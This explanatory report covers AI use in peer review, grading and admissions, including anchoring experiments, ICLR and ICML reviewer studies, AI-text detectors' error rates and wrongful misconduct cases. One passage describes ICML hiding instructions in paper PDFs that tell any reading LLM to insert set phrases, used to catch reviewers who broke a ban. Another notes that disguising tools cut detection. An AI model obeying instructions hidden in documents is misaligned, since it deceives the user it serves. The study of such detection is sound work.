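Several journals and publishers restrict the use of AI in peer review. *Fighting Fire with Fire* attributes these restrictions to concerns about confidentiality, accountability and accuracy. Reviewers who upload unpublished manuscripts to an outside service may expose the authors' ideas. Confidentiality is the easiest concern to address, because a journal can run a model under a contract that forbids the provider to keep the manuscripts or train on them. Accountability is harder, because an author who receives a false criticism needs someone to take responsibility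 for it.

Major public funders adopted similar rules for grant proposals. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to write critiques, and in September 2024, UK Research and Innovation told its assessors not to use it. Such bans protect applicants' ideas if reviewers obey them, but mainly discourage reviewers who use AI anyway from disclosing it.

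Some institutions use AI openly. Scalene reports that *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, has developed a seven-day track in which both people and AI review selected papers. In Spain, the "la Caixa" Foundation has piloted AI triage for its health research grants. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024), by foundation staff and colleagues, describes the process. Models trained on past proposals pick out new proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people check these choices before the foundation rejects any. This resembles Austin's use of GRADE and carries a similar risk for unusual proposals.

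King and Worthington suggest that a journal could publish an official prompt for AI reviews. Authors would run it on their paper, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. Turner describes how the editor could then compare this review with one generated with a private prompt, and call in human reviewers for hard cases. Bloom tried something like the first step when he had Claude review a paper he had already sent to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it earlier.

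This would give authors quick feedback and leave reviewers with fewer careless mistakes to find. It would also encourage authors to write for the model, which some respondents to the AAAI survey already feared. AI reviewers are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The private prompt offers some protection against both, but authors can still learn a lot from the public prompt about what a model rates highly.

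Conferences could also try to limit how many papers they receive. ICLR now caps submissions per person, and a conference could go further by asking for a video in which an author explains the work. Such videos might help reviewers spot authors who do not understand their own papers, although authors can rehearse their explanations and reviewers cannot interrupt to ask questions.

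## Do people judge differently when a machine has judged first?

Conferences that give AI reviews to their committees leave the decision to people. Biswas and colleagues report that at one of these conferences, AAAI-26, 55.6% of the committee members who answered a survey disagreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 13.8% agreed.

People may not notice when a machine's judgement has influenced their own. A reviewer who reads a list of faults and then finds the paper disappointing can sincerely believe that the disappointment came first. AAAI could not check the answers against decisions, because every paper that reached full review got an AI review, leaving none for comparison. The AI review also contained no score, whereas readers at UNC and Austin saw one.

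### Four ways a system can change a judgement

A suggested mark can act as an anchor, pulling the marker's own score towards it. Researchers can measure this pull by giving markers the same essay with different suggested marks, chosen at random. Suppose markers who see a 55 give the essay 60 on average, and markers who see a 70 give it 66. The suggestions are 15 marks apart and the final marks 6 apart, so the pull is 6/15, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the markers ignored the suggestion and 1 if they copied it. Some pull is reasonable, because a sensible marker gives weight to a second opinion that is usually right. A strong pull is worrying when the marker could tell that the suggested mark is wrong.

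First impressions can sway markers even when no software is involved. In an experiment with 159 lecturers and teaching assistants, those who had first watched a student give a good talk scored that student's written work higher than those who had watched a poor talk.

Systems also affect what reviewers look for. A reviewer who starts with a system's list of four weaknesses will probably check those four and may not look for a fifth. To test this, researchers could plant two faults in a paper and have the system list only one. If reviewers given the list find the listed fault more often than unaided reviewers do, but the other fault less often, the list has drawn their attention away from the rest of the paper.

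A predictive score can affect which applications readers attend to, as well as what they notice within each one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a highly selective American university whose admissions readers see each applicant's predicted probability of admission. Readers can use this score to decide which applications to read earlier and to find strong ones they might have overlooked, but the university does not admit or eliminate anyone by score alone.

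Software can also reduce the effort people put into judging. At Austin and Purdue, a quick check of the software's output replaced a full reading of many applications. Saving time is usually the reason for having the system, so shorter readings alone do not prove harm. Evidence of harm would be wrong decisions that the same people would not have made working alone.

Loss of skill is a slower effect. A lecturer who has approved a system's suggested marks for five years may no longer mark well without them. Researchers can test this by removing the system and comparing the lecturer's unaided marking with their earlier marking and with that of colleagues who never had the system.

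People can also make the opposite mistake and reject software's help when it would have improved their decisions, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Markers would show this aversion if they moved less towards a correct mark when they thought it came from software than when they thought it came from a colleague.

### Teachers who saw a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in Greek schools. The researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was wrong and which they had set themselves. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had.

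The student had answered four of the five parts correctly in the harsh version, for a fair mark of 8, and one part correctly in the lenient version, for a fair mark of 2. A list beside the work stated which answers were right, so teachers needed only simple arithmetic to find the fair mark. The table gives the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark.

| Version | Fair mark | Suggested mark | Distance, colleague label | Distance, AI label |
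|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient | 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points. So on average, teachers corrected about half of the harsh error and a little over a third of the lenient one.

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label left teachers 0.20 points further from the fair mark, a difference of 14%. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics, such as age and experience, raised the estimate to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. A difference of 0.30 points is small on a ten-point scale, but it would disadvantage students whom the software had already undermarked.

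The larger error occurred under both labels. Teachers ended up well over a point away from a mark they could easily have worked out, and the suggested 5 probably pulled their marks towards it. The experiment cannot show how strongly, because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers might have departed from the arithmetic anyway, since they mentioned in their comments that they allowed for illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances.

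The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who rated their technological skills highly. Many university lecturers would fit that description, although the differences between groups are uncertain. The teachers were also marking an invented case in a survey, for a €0.50 donation to charity. They might have been more careful if a real student could complain, or less careful if they had 80 scripts to mark.

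Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh mark because a strict AI seemed competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, when some may have been justifying what they had just done. They deferred more to a harsh mark when it had an AI label, even though they were mildly against letting AI grade, with an average willingness of about −1 on a scale from −5 to 5.

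Measuring anchoring requires a comparison with grades given without a suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a schoolteacher experiment registered for autumn 2025, includes this comparison. For each piece of work, the teacher sees no AI input, a suggested grade, or the same grade with some context and a one-sentence explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI*, another registered experiment, compares teachers who have no AI with teachers who have a trained or an untrained one, and varies the student's name to test whether AI reduces or magnifies any name-related bias. It also measures whether AI narrows the spread of marks between teachers, but a narrower spread would be hard to interpret by itself because a shared anchor also makes markers agree more.

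Another approach is to have people mark first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced English teachers marked 50 essays alone. They then saw the software's scores, confidence estimates and explanations, and could revise their own marks. Comparing the two sets of marks shows how far each person moved. But some people change their minds on any second look, so a study needs a comparison group that reconsiders without the software to separate those changes from the software's influence.

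### AI comments on reviews at ICLR 2025

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for ICLR's 2025 conference to receive private AI comments, leaving the rest as a comparison group. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, two LLMs read it alongside the paper and proposed comments. A third LLM merged their lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format.

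The comments flagged vague criticisms that reviewers should make specific, passages that might answer their questions, and unprofessional remarks. The system did not receive the reviewer's scores and did not add criticisms of the paper. Reviewers knew that an LLM had written the comments and could ignore them.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments. Reviewers in the control group revised 9.4% without comments, so the comments account for about 17 of the 26.6 percentage points. The true effect may differ slightly, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for comments but received none because the system rated them good enough already.

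Reviewers who revised after receiving the tool's comments added an average of 80 words to their reviews. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised version 89% of the time in a sample of 100 reviews. That sample favoured the tool, since it contained only reviews whose writers had adopted most of its suggestions.

The comments had much less effect on conclusions. Score changes did not differ significantly between the two groups. Of the papers with at least one selected review, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors' replies to reviewers in the selected group were 6% longer, perhaps because clearer criticism is easier to answer.

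This is encouraging for a tool that improves how people express their judgements. But it is weak evidence about what happens when people see an AI's opinion before forming their own, because these reviewers had already committed to their judgements and the comments were mostly about wording.

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. One who had revised a review reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Others said the comments had made their reviews clearer or politer, but many found them generic. Reviewers had wanted help with harder tasks, such as checking whether a paper recycled old ideas, but got advice on phrasing. One said the tool was like a critic, and that he would not go back to a review once he had finished it.

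More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. This may reflect algorithm aversion, and some of them probably missed a chance to improve their reviews, given how often blind readers preferred the revised versions. They may also have had less need to revise, if their original reviews were better. The correlation was modest, and a study of 51 volunteers cannot establish which explanation is right.

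The survey also shows the problem with relying on self-reports. Of its respondents, 56.9% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the conference's records. Those who volunteered for the survey were probably more interested in the tool than most, and some may have remembered being more diligent than they were.

### A ban on AI at ICML 2026

The 2026 reviewing policies at ICML, another large machine learning conference, are more relevant to this question because some reviewers could use LLMs while they were still forming an opinion. A conservative policy banned LLMs from every stage of reviewing. A permissive policy, which ran alongside it, let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest strengths, weaknesses or questions, or draft the review.

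The ICML 2026 organisers chose two policies because reviewers disagreed sharply. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a small survey in which about 40% of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission. The organisers left summarising off the list of permitted uses to retain human assessment. However, a reviewer who asks an LLM for help understanding a paper may still get something very like a summary.

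Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of papers in the main track. That left 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy. The conference switched a random tenth of these to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

| | Switched to the ban | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
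| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The permissive policy made reviews about 7% longer and had almost no effect on scores or decisions. Area chairs rated reviews under it slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded with useless text.

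In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores differed by 0.002 points on average. The permissive group again wrote slightly longer reviews, but this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

The conference randomised a rule that many reviewers did not follow, so the experiment does not establish that LLMs leave reviewers' judgements unchanged. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's detector, which classed 52.2% as human-written across all papers under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy. For the papers that the conference had switched at random, the figure was 58.8%.

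So about 41% of the reviews of switched papers seem to have contained AI text despite the ban, compared with 63% for the papers left under the permissive policy. The rule changed AI use in only about 22 reviews out of every 100. Any effect of AI use would therefore appear in the comparison at about a fifth of its real size. Dividing by the difference in use reverses this dilution:

effect of AI use ≈ effect of the rule / (share using AI under permission − share using AI under the ban)

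For acceptance, this gives −0.5 / (0.630 − 0.412), or −2.3 percentage points. On this estimate, a paper whose reviewers all used AI would be 2.3 points less likely to be accepted than one whose reviewers used none. With 1,686 papers in the smaller group, the half-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. Dividing by the same difference widens that margin to about 10 points, so the estimated effect of AI use ranges from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 8. That range easily includes the five-point advantage that Russo Latona and colleagues estimated for borderline papers with an AI-assisted review at ICLR's 2024 conference.

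The result for scores is more informative. The same calculation gives a difference of about 0.05 points on the six-point scale and makes a difference much above 0.2 points unlikely.

These figures depend on three assumptions that may not hold: Pangram's labels are right, the policy affected outcomes only by changing whether reviewers used AI, and AI use has the same effect on every review. As at ICLR, Pangram's labels describe the text, not how the reviewer worked, so a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses but writes them up personally counts as human. The difference of 22 points is also uncertain because the labels come from a few hundred reviews.

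The permissive policy also forbade reviewers to delegate their judgement, so even a perfect correction for dilution would not show what happens when a machine judges first. Much of the extra AI use was probably polishing and help with understanding, neither of which has to involve the AI judging the paper. A third policy requiring reviewers to read an AI's assessment before writing their own would have tested this directly, but few authors would have volunteered their papers for it.

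### What ICML's reviewers said they did

Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers and area chairs after the conference and received 1,486 responses. Of the reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. For instance, 24.2% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases, and 14.8% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. In addition, 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention.

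The conference caught far fewer people. It hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban, telling any LLM that read them to include two particular phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5% of reviews, and ICML rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. The method could only detect reviewers who had copied a paper into a chatbot, so it was bound to miss many violations. The survey probably undercounts them too. Although it was anonymous, it excluded reviewers the conference had caught and drew an unusually large share of award-winning reviewers.

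Some respondents described a kind of influence that the experiment could not measure. One said they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and another no longer felt that the review was completely their own. But 68.6% of LLM users reported no change in their sense of ownership, and of the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease.

Most users also said that LLMs had improved their reviews (76.2%) and that they had checked the output very or extremely carefully (83.7%). Area chairs' ratings of the randomised reviewers' work showed no such improvement, although dilution could hide a modest one. About three quarters of users reported saving time, and two thirds said that reviewing took less effort. These answers don't show whether users skipped work they needed to do to judge the papers or only chores such as polishing prose.

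Area chairs' own use of LLMs may matter more, since they recommend the decision. ICML gave them no specific rules, and 46.9% of the 160 who responded had used an LLM. Nearly half of those who described their use had used it to combine different reviewers' views. If the LLM's summary plays down one reviewer's serious objection, the area chair may give that objection too little weight. The experiment did not randomise area chairs' LLM use, so it could have affected papers under both policies.

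A 2026 experiment at NeurIPS should show more clearly what reviewers do. For each paper, it randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work unaided, to use an LLM freely, or to use one with structured guidance. The LLM is built into the conference's reviewing website, which logs every exchange. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing what help, if any, each reviewer had. The logs could show whether a reviewer asked for the paper's weaknesses before writing any of their own, and whether those weaknesses then appeared in the review. They will not capture any use of outside chatbots by reviewers in the unaided group.

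### Skill and practice

Experiments on one exercise or one reviewing season cannot show whether people lose skill, because losing a skill takes years. *Borrowed or kept?* comes closer. It compares people who work out their own ideas before turning to AI with people who adopt its output directly, then tests how well they reason without it. But the test follows immediately, so it measures what people keep from one session, not the effect of long disuse. The study also had trouble keeping AI out of the group meant to work without it, where researchers flagged 69 responses because the writing looked like a chatbot's.

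Kim and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of work, some in which AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to develop expertise and critical thinking, and some in which it supported learning. *Enhancing graduate students’ evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* explores whether marking with AI can train people to evaluate work. This is plausible if students have to defend their own mark against the software's, but less so if they only approve what it suggests.

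The risk is probably greatest for people who are still learning. An experienced examiner who starts using suggested marks has years of unaided marking to draw on, but a new lecturer may never learn to mark without them. PhD students were the largest group in ICML's survey, at 37% of those who gave their position. Respondents gave learning about a subfield and learning to write better reviews as reasons to review. A student who has an LLM explain every paper may learn the subfield faster but get less practice at finding flaws in arguments.

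The computer science department at Austin could run a rough test for loss of skill in admissions, because it has gone back to working without GRADE. It could measure again how closely two professors' scores for the same file agree, and compare the result with the figure from before GRADE. A drop in agreement would not prove that GRADE had caused it, because the professors and applicants have changed. A better test would be to follow the professors who served on the committee throughout, if enough of them are still there.

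## Can software tell who wrote the work, and should its verdict count?

An examiner's skill is of limited use if the work does not show what its author can do. Universities and journals treat a text partly as evidence about its writer. They infer that an applicant who writes a good essay can probably write another, and that a reviewer who raises three detailed objections has probably read the paper. These inferences relied on such documents being hard to write. A chatbot can now produce either one in a minute, so the text is weaker evidence of its writer's ability or effort.

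Universities could never be certain who wrote an applicant's work, because applicants have long had help from parents, teachers and, if they could afford them, consultants. A chatbot offers some of the same help for almost nothing, but software that looks for AI text cannot detect a consultant's help. A university that polices only AI therefore penalises applicants who use a chatbot instead of paying a consultant.

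Admissions rules on AI use also conflict. Anderson (2026), in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, points out that the Common App treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their own ideas and others allow proofreading tools. Anderson, who teaches writing to applicants from poorer families, reports that they want to learn AI's prose style so they can avoid it.

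### How many applicants write with AI

In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked for an investigation into how colleges identify applicants' use of AI and how well their methods work. Its letter cites *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a study of 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024, as evidence that such use is growing.

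The researchers could not know who had used a chatbot. They had GPT-4o write essays to the same prompts, compared its word choices with those of applicants from before ChatGPT, and used the differences to estimate how much of each later essay looked LLM-generated. In the 2023–24 cycle, the average share was about 10% for applicants with a fee waiver, a sign of low family income, and 8% for the rest. The same method gave 3–5% for earlier years, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM, so part of the 8–10% is probably error.

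It is harder to say whether essays have become more alike. In 2020, applicants with fee waivers used shorter words and simpler language on average than other applicants. By 2024 those averages had nearly met, as had the averages for admitted and rejected applicants. But two groups can have the same average while the essays within each vary as much as ever. The gap had also begun to narrow before ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues cite other research in which LLMs made individual writers more creative but their collective work less varied, so admissions essays may well be becoming more alike too.

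Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, report much heavier use. They ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, which asked for five essays and forbade generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The figure was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones. These results are compatible with the 8–10% figure, which is a share of text and comes from an earlier year.

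AI improved the essays, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, but applicants who used it were less likely to be admitted. After controlling for about 400 other measures, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for a typical user. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, applicants whose essays contained an estimated 13% LLM text had lower odds of admission, by 22% for those with fee waivers and 11% for others. In both studies, AI users may have been weaker applicants in ways the data didn't capture.

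The master's programme did not use a detector, so any penalty came from its readers' suspicions. Isley and colleagues tested how reliable such suspicions are by asking five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the AI essay about 70% of the time, against 50% by guessing. About a third of the essays they thought more likely AI than human were not ones GPTZero had classed as AI-written. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for quality and for whether AI had written them. An honest applicant can therefore lose marks for sounding like a chatbot, without ever being told of the suspicion or able to answer it.

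### What a detector measures

Detectors take two main approaches. Some use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since LLMs tend to choose likely words and people choose unlikely ones more often. The simplest version calculates an average:

L = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it, and n is the number of words. If L is above a chosen threshold, the software labels the text as AI-written. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text.

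The leading commercial detectors, including GPTZero and Pangram, are classifiers trained on large numbers of human documents and AI-written counterparts. They label a text "AI", "mixed" or "human". Pangram normally splits a long document into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the share it flags (NeurIPS, 2026). A score of 100% means that it flagged every passage, not that AI wrote every word.

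Both approaches analyse the wording, which does not show where the ideas came from. Many conferences allow reviewers to polish their own text with an LLM but not to have it write the substance, so enforcing their rules requires distinguishing these two uses.

### A test on 50,156 reviews

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can tell who wrote a peer review. They took 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs write or rewrite reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input, for a total of 50,156 reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each of five detectors labelled as AI. For reviews that involved an LLM, the figures are from the newer models and more varied prompts.

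| Detector | LLM wrote it from the paper | LLM expanded a person's key points | LLM polished a person's review | Person wrote it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The two commercial detectors, at the top, caught far more AI reviews than the three free ones. But both labelled about 3% of human reviews that LLMs had polished as AI, although the researchers had told the LLMs to preserve the content and had discarded any version that grew by more than a quarter. The risk depended on the LLM, with Pangram wrongly flagging 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B.

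Reviewers can also break such a rule by accident. When they attached the paper or forgot to forbid new content, the LLM often added its own points, and Pangram flagged about a fifth of the results. Tools that disguise AI text do not reliably prevent detection. After Saha and colleagues ran polished reviews through one, GPTZero labelled 65.6% of them as AI, up from 3.0%. The same tool cut the share of fully AI-written reviews that Pangram labelled as AI from 100% to 44.6%, but Pangram labelled most of the rest as mixed.

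Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing. They also think that the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that the detector Pangram estimated were fully AI-generated probably include many with real human input. A total ban is easier to enforce because any sign of AI counts as a breach, but Pangram would still have missed many breaches, since it labelled about three quarters of AI-polished reviews as human.

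Newer detectors have the same weakness. The one in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged no human reviews from this collection and nearly all the LLM-written ones, but it frequently labelled polished reviews as AI. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, each wrongly flagged only 0.1% of reviews from before 2023, but MELD flagged 39.5% of polished reviews and GigaCheck 7.7%. Of 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, MELD flagged about 37% and GigaCheck about 14%. Because both detectors flag some polished reviews, and GigaCheck missed about a third of fully AI-written reviews in one test, neither figure is a safe estimate of how many reviews AI wrote.

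### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time were biased against non-native writers of English. Detectors that measure how predictable a text is are prone to this bias, because people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases.

The finding may not hold for current commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT was released, so almost any flag had to be wrong. They found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants from those years, and Pangram 0.3%. This is good evidence about writing done without AI, but it comes from one programme whose applicants presumably wrote English well.

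People who write in a second language face another disadvantage because they have more reason to ask an LLM to correct or translate their work. Saha and colleagues found that detectors also wrongly flagged some reviews that an LLM had translated. If the rules allow such help, the people who need it most will be falsely accused more often than others.

### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a conference receives 75,000 reviews, about as many as NeurIPS did in 2025, with 60,000 written by people and 15,000 by LLMs. Its detector wrongly flags 1% of the human reviews and catches 96% of the AI ones, which is close to GPTZero's performance in the test. It therefore flags 600 human reviews, and if each has a different author, the conference wrongly accuses 600 people. But the detector also flags 14,400 AI reviews, so only 4% of its flags are wrong.

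That percentage depends on how common AI writing is. If p is the share of reviews that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

The table applies this to the same detector and the same 75,000 reviews.

| Share of reviews that AI wrote | AI reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
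|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 743 | 51% |
| 5% | 3,600 | 713 | 17% |
| 20% | 14,400 | 600 | 4% |
| 50% | 36,000 | 375 | 1% |

If AI writing is rare, about half of the accused are innocent. A university cannot tell which row applies to it without knowing how much its students use AI, and most figures on that come from detectors. InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) reports that Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, found some AI use in 53.6% of the Australian university work it checked between October 2025 and April 2026. Only 10% of submissions had more than 80% AI-written content. The base rate of violations is therefore much higher if a university bans any use of AI than if it bans only handing in a chatbot's essay.

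Polishing changes the calculation again. Suppose half of the 60,000 human reviewers had polished their reviews, as the rules allowed, and the conference used Pangram. At an error rate of 3.1%, Pangram would wrongly flag 930 of those 30,000 reviews, even if it never flagged an unaided one. (Saha and colleagues warn of 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews, but that would require every reviewer to have written their own review and then polished it.)

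The risk of a false flag also grows with repeated checks. If a student hands in 40 essays over a degree and each has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. They probably are not, since a style that triggers the detector once may well do so again. In that case, fewer students would be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged several times.

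### Counting, investigating and punishing

A detector can give an accurate total even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In the example with 15,000 AI reviews, it wrongly flags 600 human reviews and misses 600 AI ones, so the total is exactly right. Kim and colleagues used Pangram's aggregate results to compare AI use under ICML's two policies, without consequences for any reviewer. Errors rarely cancel exactly, but researchers who know the error rates can correct for them. They also have to agree on what counts as AI writing, as the gap between MELD and GigaCheck shows.

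A flag can also lead someone to look for better evidence, such as earlier drafts, invented references, or whether the writer can explain the work. NeurIPS did this in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. For 123 papers with high scores from the detector Pangram, it asked authors for a version history showing that AI edits had added no new substance. This lets honest authors answer the flag, provided they kept their drafts.

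NeurIPS considered the evidence sufficient to reject another 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, normally without appeal. It rejected 77 of these solely because Pangram had flagged at least 90% of the paper. It rejected the others because of a lower score combined with something else, such as a declaration that the authors had not used AI.

This is stronger evidence than a flag on one short review. NeurIPS had Pangram check passages of about 100 words, and if errors in different passages were independent, an honest paper would almost never have most of its passages flagged. But Saha and colleagues point out that an author's style might mislead the detector throughout a paper. The organisers had checked Pangram on 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none reached even 50%. They also tested permitted uses, such as copy-editing, and got no false flags, but on only ten passages per use.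 A detector that wrongly flags 3% of passages would make no mistakes on ten passages about three times in four.

ICML 2026 relied on its hidden instructions to LLMs instead of a general detector because it wanted proof. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the planted phrases by chance, and that a person checked every flagged review. The conference flagged 795 reviews by 506 people and rejected 497 of their own papers. It removed 51 of the reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

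The phrases showed that the reviewer had used an LLM on the paper, though not that the LLM had judged it. That was enough because these reviewers had accepted a total ban. Under ICML's other policy, which allowed some uses, the same evidence would have proved little. The method probably missed many offenders. ICML could be nearly certain that the reviewers it punished had broken the ban, but their co-authors lost the papers too.

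### University cases

Universities have accused students on much weaker evidence. In autumn 2024 a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave Orion Newby, a first-year student, zero for an essay after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and supplied results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human. He was on a programme for students with autism and related conditions and had received tutoring for the essay. According to *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a summary by the law firm LCW, the same integrity officer found against him and then rejected his appeal.

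In January 2026 a state court ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newsday quotes the judge as calling the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Two detectors' results supported Newby and a third's did not. This did not prove that he wrote the essay, but the university had never properly dealt with the conflicting results.

Australian Catholic University had the same problem on a larger scale. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, cites internal documents recording nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university calls these figures substantially overstated and says it dismissed about a quarter of referrals, including any based only on Turnitin's detector. But documents Bergin cites suggest staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Staff asked some students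 for their notes and internet search histories. The university took six months to clear one nursing student and withheld her results while she was applying for jobs. It dropped the detector in March 2025.

The student ombudsman for England and Wales, the OIA, says that the university has to prove misconduct. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an OIA case in which a postgraduate's essay contained apparently invented references as well as text that Turnitin had flagged. The student said the references were recording errors, and the university agreed to reconsider after the OIA questioned how fully it had explained its decision. An invented reference is much better evidence than a detector's style score, because anyone can check whether the source exists and ask the student where it came from.

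### Universities that dropped detectors

Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects the policies of several American universities. Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after estimating that, with a 1% error rate, the tool could have mislabelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted the year before. Yale has also disabled the feature, and Cornell thinks detection is unlikely to provide a workable solution. Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. Its detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated almost 1,500 false flags. These estimates are slightly high because they assume that every piece of work was human-written. But Washington State also had direct evidence of harm, since a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible"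 because the detector was the only evidence.

Mashabane (2026) found in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that some South African universities had stopped using detectors and that many others did not accept them as conclusive evidence. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania, by contrast, let its contract lapse because of new terms, according to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

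Lecturers can still suspect students after the software is turned off, but they may have only their own impressions to go on. In Isley and colleagues' test, admissions officers were much less accurate than commercial detectors. A university that gives up detection therefore needs assessments that rely less on knowing who wrote an essay at home. The University of Sydney, for example, now allows AI in certain assessments, so staff have to establish authorship in fewer cases.

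## When does human oversight catch mistakes?

Human oversight consists of arrangements that let a person understand, check, change or stop what a system does. Adelphi and Australian Catholic University both had staff who could have overruled Turnitin's detector, but Orion Newby still received a misconduct finding. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

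### What an overseer needs

To catch mistakes, an overseer needs information that did not come from the system, and the competence and time to use it. They also need authority to override the system's output, and feedback on whether their overrides were right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) adds self-control, which automation bias can weaken, and intentions that fit the job.

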